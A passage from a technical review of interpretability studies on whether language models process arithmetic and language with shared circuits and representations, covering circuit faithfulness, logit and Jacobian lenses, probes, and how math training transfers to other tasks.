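Every circuit included all of the model's feed-forward layers. Most of the edges shared by all the circuits connected one feed-forward layer to another, and these connections occurred at every depth. Removing the shared edges lowered the median IoU from 0.11 to 0.10, so they account for only part of the overlap.

Cross-task faithfulness separated formal from functional tasks more clearly. The median was 0.11 between two formal tasks and 0.14 between two functional ones, but only 0.01 or 0.05 between a formal and a functional task, depending on which task the circuit came from. When the researchers clustered the tasks by which circuits performed them best, all the formal tasks fell into one group. The separation was even clearer when they built circuits from whole components or individual neurons instead of edges.

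Hanna and colleagues argue that cross-task faithfulness is a valid measure of whether two mechanisms are similar because it accounts for each edge's importance. But a median of 0.11 means a circuit for one formal task typically recovers about a tenth of the model's performance on another. The formal tasks form a group mainly because circuits for functional tasks recover even less of the model's performance on them.

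### The same sum in different tasks

Hanna and colleagues tested only one purely arithmetic task, in one model. Kisako and colleagues designed their 2026 study to separate arithmetic from the way it is written. They compared ten tasks in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, using 500 pairs of prompts per task.

| Task | Example prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
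| Sum in digits | The answer to 2 * 1 + 3 = is | 5 |
| Sum in words | The answer to two times one plus three equals is | five |
| Word problem | A story about how many eggs some ducks lay | 18 |
| Spelling out | The spelled-out form of 2 * 1 + 3 = is | two times one plus three |
| Converting to digits | The numerical formula for two times one plus three is | 2 * 1 + 3 |
| Arithmetic parsing | The first term to calculate in 6 + 2 * 5 is | 2 * 5 |
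| Sentence parsing | The head word of the lowest constituent of 'many students study' is | students |
| Subject-verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are |
| Pronoun agreement | Maria said that | she |
| Naming a category | Roses, and other | flower |

The two parsing tasks have a similar structure. In "6 + 2 * 5", the multiplication forms a group inside the larger expression. In "many students study", the words "many students" form a group, and its main word is "students". If models handled nested structure the same way in both domains, it would likely show up in these two tasks.

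Kisako and colleagues found the circuits with EAP-IG and defined them in three ways: the top 2.5% of edges, the top 5%, and the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 0.85 on its own task. They published the underlying cross-task scores for the 2.5% circuits. The next table gives each score as a percentage of the score that the target task's own circuit achieves.

| Circuit taken from | Task it performs | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
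|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum in digits | Sum in words | 94% | 93% | 116% |
| Sum in words | Sum in digits | 90% | 102% | 63% |
| Spelling out | Sum in digits | 71% | 80% | 61% |
| Sum in digits | Spelling out | 47% | 41% | 23% |
| Arithmetic parsing | Sentence parsing | 35% | 20% | 4% |
| Sentence parsing | Arithmetic parsing | 24% | 32% | −17% |
| Subject-verb agreement | Sum in digits | 40% | 40% | 5% |
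| Sum in digits | Subject-verb agreement | 16% | −1% | −13% |

The circuits for sums in digits and in words are close to interchangeable in the two larger models shown, and have a relatively high IoU. Yet Kisako and colleagues (2025) could separate the activations for these two formats perfectly. Activations can therefore be separable even when the processing is largely shared, so a gap between prose and digits in a plot of activations is not enough to show that a model calculates differently in each.

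The wording of the two prompts cannot easily explain this result. Both prompts begin with "The answer to", but the circuits for the two conversion tasks are also interchangeable, even though those tasks have different instructions and opposite input and output formats. In Llama and Qwen3-8B, each conversion task's circuit, when used on the other task, recovers at least 95% of the score of that task's own circuit.

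Changing the task made more difference than changing how the expression was written. The circuit for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" recovers less than half of the score on spelling it out, while the spelling circuit recovers between 61% and 80% of the score on calculation. Kisako and colleagues suggest that the fixed circuit size of 2.5% is more than spelling needs, so the spelling circuit probably includes extra edges that happen to help with calculation. When they used the smallest sufficient circuits in Qwen3-8B, the spelling circuits became worse at other tasks, and the division between arithmetic and language became clearer.

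Neither parsing circuit is much use for the other's task, so there is no sign of a common mechanism for nested structure. The circuit for parsing arithmetic is not much use for calculation either. In Qwen3-8B, its faithfulness on sums in digits is 0.24, the same as that of the circuit for subject-verb agreement. Kisako and colleagues suspect that models do not first decide which term to calculate, as a person might, and may instead rely on memorised results or rules of thumb.

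### How complete the separation is

Kisako and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and language circuits are largely dissociated, but their scores support this much better when the arithmetic circuit is tested on language than the reverse. In Llama and Qwen3-8B, the circuit for sums in digits recovers at most 19% of the score on any of the four language tasks, while the circuits for those tasks recover between 29% and 59% of the score on sums. Some of this recovery may come from the feed-forward backbone that Hanna and colleagues found in every circuit. Scores for random circuits of the same size would show how much of the recovery is above chance.

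The language tasks are also only loosely related. In Llama, the circuit for pronoun agreement recovers 59% of the score on subject-verb agreement, but in Qwen3-8B only 19%. This agrees with Hanna and colleagues' finding that formal tasks have little in common. The evidence is therefore stronger for a distinct arithmetic circuit than for a single language circuit.

Kisako and colleagues grouped the tasks in each model by what each task's circuit could perform, then measured how well the groupings agreed across models. The mean adjusted Rand index, where 1 is perfect agreement, was between 0.45 and 0.63, depending on the number of groups. Individual pairs of models ranged from 0.20 to 1. The heights at which tasks joined in the clustering trees correlated at 0.95 or above among Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma, but only at 0.45 to 0.59 between Llama and the others. So the groupings vary between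 models in ways that family and size don't fully explain.

In the 2025 study, a linear probe put the activations for word problems on the language side of the boundary. Yet in Llama and Qwen3-8B, the word-problem circuit performs sums written in digits at least as well as the circuit for those sums does. If the models had been solving the word problems, this would be strong evidence that activations on the language side can feed an arithmetic circuit.

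The models mostly failed to solve the story problems. Qwen3-8B answered only 36.8% correctly, and Llama did worse. A circuit can still score well because faithfulness depends only on whether the model ranks the correct answer above the answer to the same story with different numbers. The model could do this partly by detecting which numbers are in the prompt, so the shared edges may reflect reading numbers more than calculating.

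Another weakness is that Kisako and colleagues found and tested the circuits using only the first token of each answer. When the answer is "two times one plus three", that token is "two", so the spelling task only requires finding the first number and writing it in another format. Gemma 2 splits numbers into single digits, as Hanna and colleagues mention, so for an answer of 27 the score depends only on the "2".

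Kisako and colleagues tested the same circuits in Qwen3-8B on complete answers for four of the tasks. The pattern for sums in words hardly changed. But on arithmetic parsing, the circuits for agreement and for naming categories did much worse than before, which suggests that their earlier scores were partly due to the scoring method. The researchers did not search for new circuits using complete answers.

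Two circuits may not be independent even if they share few edges. Kisako and colleagues found that edge overlap does not always match cross-task faithfulness, and suggest that a small set of edges may be important for several tasks. In that case, counting shared edges would understate how much the tasks have in common. The low overlap between language and arithmetic therefore does not rule out a shared representation, such as the "semantic hub" that some researchers propose.

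### One circuit or several

All of these comparisons assume that each task has one circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery*, first posted in May 2026, tests that assumption by mixing addition with problems that list which object is in which box and then ask what one of the boxes contains. The researchers searched for a circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using addition alone, the box problems alone, and an equal mixture, keeping the top 5% of edges each time.

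| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on box problems |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Box problems | 0.12 | 0.60 |

Neither single-task circuit could perform the other task, but the mixed circuit could perform both. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the circuit for box problems, and 2% in neither. EAP-IG had combined two mechanisms, and the faithfulness scores did not reveal this.

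This matters for the question Sedov and colleagues raised. Finding a single circuit that handled both language and arithmetic would not be enough to show that a model had integrated them, because a search would also find such a circuit if the model kept the two mechanisms separate and the examples included both.

A circuit can also fail to transfer between variants of the same task. The researchers made 32 variants of four tasks by changing details such as the syntax or the number of items, and tested whether the circuit for one variant worked on another. Circuits worked in both directions for only 43 of 136 pairs, in one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. On the box problems in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits transferred better between variants of addition,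 working in both directions for three pairs and in one direction for two, but the researchers tested only those five pairs.

To address this, they group the examples before searching for circuits. For each example, they record which edges have the largest estimated effects and compress this record to 20 numbers with PCA. They then cluster the examples with k-means, without using the task labels. In all three mixtures of different tasks, every cluster contained examples from only one task.

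However, the clusters corresponded only to parts of tasks. In GPT-2, one mixture of repeated sequences and sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" produced seven clusters, three for the sequences and four for the sentences.

The tasks are also worded differently, which could contribute to this separation, as it can with clusters of activations. Clustering by edges has the advantage of producing a circuit for each cluster that researchers can test. In the GPT-2 mixture, circuits from the sequence clusters worked well on sequences and scored close to zero on nearly all the sentences, and the reverse held for the sentence clusters. Circuits from random splits of the examples worked on both tasks. The results were less clear within a single task, where the clusters for many pairs of variants showed no more structure than random splits.

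### Groups within addition

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, compared circuits within addition alone. Sun divided sums of two numbers into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight, and studied them in Gemma-2-2B. Sun scored the importance of all of the model's more than 79,000 edges for every subtask, rather than keeping only the top edges. Sun treated two subtasks as similar if the edges had a similar order of importance in both, measured by rank correlation.

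The number of groups depended on how similar two subtasks had to be:

| Minimum rank correlation | Groups |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | One, containing all 64 subtasks |
| 0.6 | About five |
| Close to 1 | 64, one for each subtask |

At 0.6, one group consisted of sums where both numbers had the same length, and another of sums where the lengths differed by one digit. The remaining groups were sums with a longer first number, sums with a longer second number, and sums with a single-digit second number.

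There is no single correct threshold, just as there is none for cutting a tree of activations. Sun takes the single group at a threshold of 0.4 as a sign that some components are important for arithmetic in general. The finer groups show that the model does not use these components the same way for every sum.

Sun argues that a model that understood *a* + *b* = *b* + *a* would use the same circuit whichever number came first. Gemma's circuits for sums with a longer first number and sums with a longer second number fell into different groups, and its accuracy on some sums changed by more than 20% when the lengths were reversed. Format could explain part of the difference, though. Gemma 2 reads numbers one digit at a time, so reversing the lengths also moves the plus sign and the second number within the prompt.

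Accuracy fell gradually within a group as the numbers got longer, and often dropped sharply from one group to the next. Sun measured accuracy separately from the circuits, so this is some evidence that the groups reflect how the model calculates. However, the length of the numbers affects both, and Sun did not change the circuits to see whether accuracy would also change.

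## Evidence that arithmetic and language share a representation

Activations from language and arithmetic tasks can form separate clusters, and the tasks can use largely different circuits, even if the model represents some information the same way in both. For example, the activations for "5+3" and "five plus three" might differ with the format of the input but still represent the numbers the same way.

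Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* that this kind of sharing is common. They propose that a language model maps different types of input, including languages, arithmetic, code and images, into one space where inputs with similar meanings lie close together. They call this space a semantic hub, after a theory that one region of the human brain combines knowledge from sight, hearing and other sources.

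### Sums in digits and in words

Wu and colleagues wrote 1,123 additions and multiplications in both digits and English words. The second number was always between 1 and 9, and the result had at most two digits. They measured the cosine similarity between every expression in digits and every expression in words, at each layer.

| Type of pair | Example | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact translation | "5+3" and "five plus three" | 1,123 |
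| Equal value | "5+3" and "two plus six" | 13,293 |
| Different value | "5+3" and "nine plus six" | 1,247,836 |

Exact translations were the most similar. Pairs of equal value were less similar than that, but still more similar than pairs of different value.

Wu and colleagues point out that the result for exact translations is unsurprising. The embeddings of "5" and "five" are already close, so averaging the embeddings in each expression would produce a high similarity. They find the pairs that are equal in value more interesting, but embeddings could explain part of that result too. Because the second number is at most 9, two additions with the same result must have first numbers within 8 of each other, as in "47+5" and "forty-nine plus three". Numbers that close together probably have similar embeddings.

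The count of 13,293 also seems to include the exact translations, because adding it to the count for different values gives 1,123 × 1,123, the total number of possible pairs. If the average similarity also includes them, they make up about 8% of the equal-value group and raise its score slightly.

Another experiment in the same paper controls better for vocabulary. It compared English sentences with formal descriptions of their meaning, such as who sold what to whom. The researchers swapped two names in each description, which changed its meaning but not its words. Sentences were more similar to the correct description than to the altered one, although the difference was small in one model. A similar test for arithmetic could check whether "8-3" is closer to "eight minus three" than to "three minus eight".

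To find where in the model the similarity arises, Wu and colleagues subtracted the average similarity of pairs that were not translations. The remaining similarity was highest in the early-middle layers and gradually fell to nearly zero. Sedov and colleagues showed LLaMA's arithmetic cluster only at the last layer, where this kind of similarity would be hard to detect even if the model had relied on it earlier.

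### The logit lens

Wu and colleagues also used the logit lens, a method that the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. To make its prediction, a model multiplies the last layer's activation by a matrix *O*, which gives each token its logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The logit lens does the same with the activation *h* from an earlier layer:

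probabilities at layer *l* = softmax(*O* *h*ₗ)

The result is roughly what the model would predict if it skipped the remaining layers.

When Llama-3 processed Chinese text, the logit lens gave the English translation of the next word a higher probability than the Chinese word from about layer 17 to layer 31. The Chinese word became more probable only at the very end. The pattern was reversed in a model trained mainly on Chinese, where English text produced activations closer to Chinese tokens in the middle layers.

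For arithmetic, the researchers used incomplete equations such as "8=5+", where the next token should be "3", and compared the probabilities of "3" and "three" at each layer. The two were similar until about layer 25 of 32, after which the digit was far more likely. This is weaker evidence than the result for Chinese, because the English word was only about as likely as the digit. In the earliest layers, the two probabilities may be similar just because neither number can be read from the activations yet.

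A PCA plot shows the activations passing near the English number words in the middle layers before they reach the digits. But the researchers chose the plot's two dimensions to fit the output vectors for digits and number words, so the plot is only weak evidence that the activations come close to the words.

### Changing a sum with English words

Wu and colleagues tested whether the model uses what these activations have in common. They took a vector from English prompts and tried to use it to change the model's answers to sums written in digits.

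Take the equation "4=1+3". The researchers recorded activations from English prompts that called for "two" or "three" as the next word. An example is "Eight equals to five plus", which calls for "three". They subtracted the activation for "three" from the one for "two" and added the difference to the activation at the plus sign in "4=1+". They expected the model to write "2" instead of "3", and then to add "+1" so that the equation was still correct:

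4=1+2+1

They tried this on all 846 additions and counted a success only when the model produced both the smaller number and the "+1". The success rate increased with the size of the added vector and reached more than 90%.

This is good evidence that a direction associated with a number in English prose has a corresponding effect in an equation written in digits. It is less informative about the shared space in the early-middle layers, because Wu and colleagues added the vector at layer 25 in Llama-3 and layer 30 in Llama-2. Both models have 32 layers, so by then the activation may mostly represent the next token, and the intervention could work because the output vectors for "two" and "2" are similar. They tried to avoid this problem by using activations from inside the model instead of the output vectors, but that makes less difference so close to the output.

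They also take the "+1" as a sign that the intervention changed the model's reasoning. However, once the model has written "4=1+2", adding "+1" is the obvious way to correct the equation. Giving "4=1+2" to the unmodified model would show whether it also adds "+1".

### Reasoning and recall

A different kind of sharing appears when researchers group questions by whether they require reasoning or recall. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied this in four model families with 7 to 9 billion parameters. At each layer, they calculated a direction from the last token's activations:

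*r* = average activation for reasoning questions − average activation for recall questions

The reasoning questions included GSM8K word problems and translations of them into other languages. The recall questions came from PopQA, a set of factual questions, and from Chinese exams in the humanities. The researchers also used MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and had GPT-4o rate how much reasoning each required.

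In the middle layers, activations for reasoning questions mostly pointed along *r*, and those for recall questions mostly pointed in the opposite direction. In LLaMA3-8B, the rank correlation between a question's position along *r* and GPT-4o's rating was 0.84. Programming tasks, which arguably need both reasoning and recall, lay near the boundary.

This division differs from the one between language and arithmetic. Kisako and colleagues' classifier labelled GSM8K problems as language, whereas Hong and colleagues found them on the reasoning side of their boundary. Both results can be true because a word problem can read like ordinary text but require calculation, as a bare sum does.

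Hong and colleagues then added a multiple of *r* to the activations, shifting them towards reasoning for the reasoning questions and towards recall for the others. They chose the size of the multiple using separate validation data. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro reasoning questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 49.0 → 53.1 | 24.2 → 33.5 | 33.4 → 35.6 |
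| Gemma2-9B | 61.9 → 63.5 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 29.2 → 30.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 → 36.2 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 30.1 → 30.9 |
| OLMo2-7B | 11.5 → 12.3 | 11.3 → 16.5 | 19.2 → 20.1 |

The models therefore appear to use the direction to some extent, although most of the gains on GSM8K and PopQA are small. Pushing towards reasoning raised accuracy on GSM8K, and pushing the other way raised it on the MMLU-Pro recall questions.

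It is less clear that *r* represents reasoning in general. Questions that require reasoning often contain numbers, so *r* could partly reflect quantities in the text. Agreement across languages does not rule this out, because a German word problem contains the same digits as its English translation. A stronger test would compare reasoning questions without numbers to recall questions with many, such as questions about dates.

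### A workspace that many tasks use

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a shared representation in Claude, a family of AI models made by their employer, Anthropic. They wanted to know whether language models have something that functions like a global workspace, which in neuroscience is a limited store of information that many specialised processes can use.

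They began by improving on the logit lens, which assumes that middle layers represent information in the same coordinates as the last layer. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates how a small change at one layer affects the final activations:

*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*ₗ

The average covers 1,000 prompts and includes effects on later tokens as well as the current one. Multiplying an activation by *J*ₗ before applying the logit lens gives a list of the words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. If *J*ₗ were the identity matrix, this would be the ordinary logit lens.

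Each token has its own direction at each layer. An activation's J-space component is the part that a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, can reproduce. This component never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in activations.

The J-lens reveals intermediate steps in arithmetic. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", Claude Opus 4.5 has to calculate 21, then 42, then 49. In that order, the numbers reached the top of the J-lens's list about 71% of the way through the model, about 79% of the way through, and only in the final layers. Replacing activations at different layers confirmed this order.

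In another test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. As the model copied the word "crookedly", the J-lens list included "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine", then "seven". This result partly supports Wu and colleagues' finding that number words appear in the middle layers even when the expression uses digits. It comes from a different method and a different family of models.

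### What runs without the workspace

To find out which abilities depend on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.5 on 14 tasks while removing the ten most active J-lens directions at each token, across a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to output, so that the removal would disrupt its internal reasoning rather than its ability to write the answer.

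| Effect of removal | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none | MMLU multiple-choice questions, SQuAD, classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, finding the odd one out |
| Large | Multi-step factual questions, analogies, translation, summarising, trivia questions, decoding a simple cipher, writing sonnets |
| Depends on how the model answers | GSM8K |

On the tasks in the second row, the modified Sonnet 4.5 did much worse than the smaller, unmodified Haiku 4.5. On GSM8K, the modification affected Sonnet much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers suggest that writing the steps down reduces the need to keep them in the J-space.

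The model may need the J-space when it has to work something out internally and then build an answer from it. Dividing the tasks into language and arithmetic does not explain the results, since translation and sonnets depend on the J-space while SQuAD and grammatical judgements hardly do. Dividing them into reasoning and recall does not explain the results either, since performance fell on trivia questions but not on MMLU questions, many of which require factual knowledge.

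The model can apparently keep track of a quantity without using the J-space, even though it uses the J-space to report that quantity. The researchers gave the model passages with lines of roughly equal length. When it continued a passage, it broke its lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens list. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked how many characters the line contained. Swapping the J-lens directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed one answer from 46 to 65, but had no effect on where the model broke its lines.

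Small numbers may be an exception to the general pattern of shared representations. Swapping "France" for "China" in the J-space changed Claude's answers about a country's capital, language and continent, as we would expect if many processes used the same representation. Across four categories, such swaps produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a stronger intervention. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or that its working representation of a small number may not match the J-lens direction for that number's token.

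These results suggest that distance between clusters is a poor measure of whether two tasks use the workspace. More than 90% of the variation in activations lies outside the J-space, and this variation probably determines most of the distance. Two tasks could therefore depend on the same J-space content even if their clusters are far apart.

### An example in three dimensions

Two clusters can be completely separate and still share a representation, as a small example shows. Suppose every activation consists of three numbers. The first represents format, and is 5 for prose and −5 for symbols. The inputs express the values 1 to 5, which the model centres on zero by subtracting 3.

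In symbols, the model puts the value on the second axis. The number 5, for example, becomes (−5, 2, 0). A probe trained on symbols could learn this rule:

value = 3 + second number in the activation

Whether the probe also works on prose depends on how the model arranges the values there.

| Where prose values lie | Activation for "five" | What the probe reads | Values from 1 to 5 it gets right after rounding |
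|---|---|---|---|
| On the second axis | (5, 2, 0) | 5 | All five |
| On the third axis | (5, 0, 2) | 3 | One |
| Halfway between the two axes | (5, 1.41, 1.41) | 4.41 | Three |

In all three arrangements, the centres of the prose and symbol clusters are exactly 10 apart, and the average squared distance between a prose activation and a symbol activation is 104. A linear probe for format would be 100% accurate in each, as Kisako and colleagues' probe was for language and arithmetic. We can't tell from any of these measurements whether the two formats share a representation of value.

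Merging the clusters would not create a shared representation either. If we set the first number to zero for every input, the centres of the two clusters coincide, but if the prose values are on the third axis, the probe still outputs 3 for all of them. Moving two clusters together can therefore leave their values as incompatible as before, which bears on Sedov and colleagues' question about whether a model needs a single cluster to generalise.

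### Training a probe in one cluster and testing it in the other

The example suggests training a probe on activations from one cluster and testing it, unchanged, on the other. Neuroscientists use a version of this test, called cross-condition generalisation, to find out whether brain activity represents something the same way in different situations.

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) applies this test to language models. The researchers divide eight conditions into two classes of four. They train a linear classifier on three conditions from each class and test it on the remaining two, then average the accuracy over all 16 ways of choosing the test conditions. For example, a classifier could learn to tell small numbers from large ones when they are written as digits, and then be tested on numbers written as words.

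The paper reports accuracy from ordinary cross-validation separately. It also uses a parallelism score, which measures whether the direction from one class to the other stays the same across conditions. In the three arrangements above, the cosine similarity between the direction in which values increase in prose and the direction in which they increase in symbols is 1, 0 and 0.71 respectively.

Training one probe on both formats is not enough. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that a linear probe could read the size of numbers in Mistral-7B in both decimal and scientific notation almost perfectly (R² above 0.998, where 1 is perfect). But the probe's training data included both notations. In the example, such a probe could read both formats even if the values were on different axes, by using the rule

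value = 3 + second number + third number

The high score therefore shows that one probe can decode a number's size from either notation, but not that the model represents size in the same direction for both.

### Numbers in digits and in words

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, carried out a direct test of transfer from digits to words. They first found that Llama 3 8B represents each digit of a number by a position on a circle. For a digit *t*, the probe looks for the point

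(cos(2π*t*/10), sin(2π*t*/10))

so that each step from one digit to the next is a turn of 36 degrees, and 9 is next to 0. A separate probe reads each digit, and together they give the whole number. The researchers trained the probes on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000, all written in digits. On 200 other numbers, the probes recovered every digit 91% of the time, averaged over all but the first few layers.

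They then applied the same probes to the words from "zero" to "fifty". Accuracy varied between layers and was highest at layer 14, at 68.6% (35 of the 51 numbers). Random guessing within that range would be right about 2% of the time. The model therefore seems to represent numbers in similar directions in both formats, though the match is incomplete. The gap between 91% and 68.6% only roughly measures the mismatch, because 91% is an average over layers for a wider range of numbers and 68.6% comes from the best layer.

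There is also some evidence that the model uses these directions. When Levy and Geva reversed the position of one digit on its circle, which should turn 375 into 325, for example, the output changed exactly as intended in 10% to 15% of cases, compared with about 0.1% if they had replaced the number with a random one. But they tried this only with digits, so their result does not show whether the model uses the same directions for number words.

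Models' accuracy on sums in different formats is consistent with partial sharing. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, report that models solve sums in digits almost perfectly but are much less accurate when the same sums are written in words. They also report that the overlap between the circuits for the two formats helps predict which of the sums in words a model gets right.

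### Numbers in prose and in equations

In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) kept the numbers in digits and changed the text around them. They trained some probes on numbers in ordinary prose about topics such as medicine, cooking and dates, and others on numbers in artificially generated mathematical expressions. They used Llama 3.2 1B, the model in which Sedov and colleagues had found separate clusters for language and arithmetic.

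Probes trained on prose and probes trained on mathematical expressions both worked well on new numbers in the kind of text they had been trained on. Only the probes trained on prose also worked on the other kind. So Llama 3.2 1B has a representation of numbers common to prose and mathematical expressions, but training a probe only on expressions did not isolate it.

The three-dimensional example can reproduce this asymmetry. Suppose symbols put the value on both the second and third axes, while prose uses only the second. The number 5 is then (−5, 2, 2) in symbols and (5, 2, 0) in prose. A probe trained on prose uses the second axis, which also works for symbols. A probe trained on symbols can use either axis, and standard methods would normally divide the weight equally between them:

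value = 3 + (second number + third number) ÷ 2

A probe can decode symbols perfectly but decode the prose "five" as 4, even though the two formats share an axis. Failure to transfer in one direction is therefore weak evidence against a shared representation, while successful transfer is good evidence for one. Researchers should test both directions and train on varied inputs.

Štefánik and colleagues tested whether a probe could read a number in the input, and Levy and Geva did the same for single number words with no surrounding text. Neither tested whether the answer to a calculation has the same representation in a bare equation and in a word problem, which would show more directly whether a model has integrated arithmetic with language. A suitable experiment would train a probe to read the answer from the last token of equations such as "3*1-2=?" and apply it to short word problems with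 the same answers, then do the reverse. It should include only problems that the model solves without writing out its steps.

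## Whether tasks that lie together transfer to each other

If clusters matter for generalisation, training a model on one task should help other tasks in the same cluster more than it helps distant ones. Testing this requires measuring both how close the tasks' activations are and how much training on one task changes performance on another, using the same set of tasks. Few studies have measured both, and most of those leave out arithmetic.

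### From mathematics to other tasks

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured transfer from mathematics in more than 20 openly available models trained to reason, all of them strong at mathematics. They tested whether these models had also improved at other reasoning tasks, such as programming and planning, and at tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions.

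For each group of tasks, they averaged the relative gain over the model's starting version, which is (new score − old score) ÷ old score. They then calculated

transferability index = average gain on the other group ÷ average gain on mathematics × 100

A positive index means that performance on the other group improved along with mathematics.

The training method predicted the index better than the model's size or design did. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce solutions that someone else has written. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Models trained with reinforcement learning had consistently higher indices, while supervised models often had negative ones on tasks that need little reasoning.

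The surveyed models also differed in their training data, so Huan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base both ways on the same mathematics problems. For supervised fine-tuning, they used step-by-step solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and kept only those with the right final answer. For reinforcement learning, they rewarded right answers. The table shows percentage scores.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before training | Supervised | Reinforcement |
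|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four mathematics sets (average) | Competition-style problems | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | Medical questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA | Questions about a passage | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
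| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | Spotting invented information | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The model trained with reinforcement learning improved on every benchmark. The supervised model improved almost as much at mathematics but became worse at programming, slightly worse on medical questions, and much worse on the last four benchmarks.

Some of these changes probably reflect the form of the answers more than ability. HaluEval requires a yes-or-no judgement, so the supervised model's score of 2.3% is far below chance and suggests that it was no longer answering in the expected form. Consistent with this, when Huan and colleagues asked the model for a resignation email, it filled its response with words such as "Hmm" and "Wait", which it could have picked up from the solutions it had learned to reproduce.

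The starting scores of 10.7% on ACPBench and 10.0% on CoQA are also suspiciously low, and they affect the index heavily because it divides by them. CoQA alone accounts for almost 90% of the average relative gain from reinforcement learning on the last four benchmarks. Without it, the index for that group falls from 29 to about 5. For the other reasoning tasks, the scores in the table give an index of about 84 for reinforcement learning and 86 for supervised fine-tuning, although Huan and colleagues report 80 and 69. Without ACPBench, the recalculated indices fall to about 15 for reinforcement learning and roughly zero for supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning still has the advantage, but it benefits other tasks less than the published indices suggest.

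Both versions started from the same model, with the same distance between mathematics and the other tasks, and trained on the same problems. Yet one got better at following instructions and the other got much worse, so the initial arrangement of clusters cannot determine transfer by itself.

The study provides weaker evidence about bare arithmetic. Competition problems and their solutions contain plenty of ordinary language, so they may not lie in the same cluster as the sums that Sedov and colleagues plotted.

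### How far a model moved

Huan and colleagues looked for an explanation in the activations. They ran the same inputs through the model before and after training and used PCA to find two main directions at each layer. They averaged the activations' positions along each direction, then averaged the results over all layers to get one point for each model. With *a* for the average change along the first direction and *b* for the average position along the second,

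shift = √(*a*² + (*b* after training − *b* before training)²)

On mathematics inputs, this shift was 8.5 for the model trained with reinforcement learning and 19.2 for the supervised model in the table. The reinforcement learning model also shifted less on the other two groups of tasks. Huan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning preserves the model's internal representations, which would explain why it does less damage.

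The shift measures how far training moves a model's activations for a task, not how close two tasks are to each other. If training moves the activations for mathematics and for ordinary questions by 10 in the same direction, the distance between them stays the same. If it moves each set by 5 towards the other, the shifts are half as large but the distance shrinks by 10.

Averaging over layers can also hide movement, since a change of +10 in half the layers and −10 in the other half averages to zero. The sign of each PCA direction is arbitrary, so the software's sign convention, rather than the model, may determine whether the changes at two layers add up or cancel out.

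The results on tasks that need little reasoning also do not fit the explanation. The next table includes a second supervised model, trained on solutions that the larger model generated with its thinking mode off.

| Training | Average shift | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 36.9 | 53.2 |
| Supervised, thinking mode on | 38.2 | 21.1 |
| Supervised, thinking mode off | 113.7 | 29.0 |

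The first two models moved almost the same distance, but one scored more than twice as high as the other. The third moved about three times as far as the second and scored higher.

Two other studies also suggest caution about measuring total movement. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) reports that activations in the mathematics versions of Qwen2.5 differ from those in the general versions mainly in a small fraction of dimensions. A few dimensions could therefore dominate a measure of distance. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, and found that the layers that changed most were often not the ones with the most important components for the task.

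### Why closeness can help or harm

A short calculation shows how the position of activations could affect transfer. Suppose a model takes one small training step on task A. Let *g* be the gradient for a task, which lists how quickly the model's loss (its error on that task) changes with each weight. The step moves the weights against A's gradient, so for a step of size η

change in loss on B ≈ −η × (*g*_A · *g*_B)

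Training on task A lowers the loss on task B if the gradients of the two tasks point in similar directions, and raises it if they point in opposite directions.

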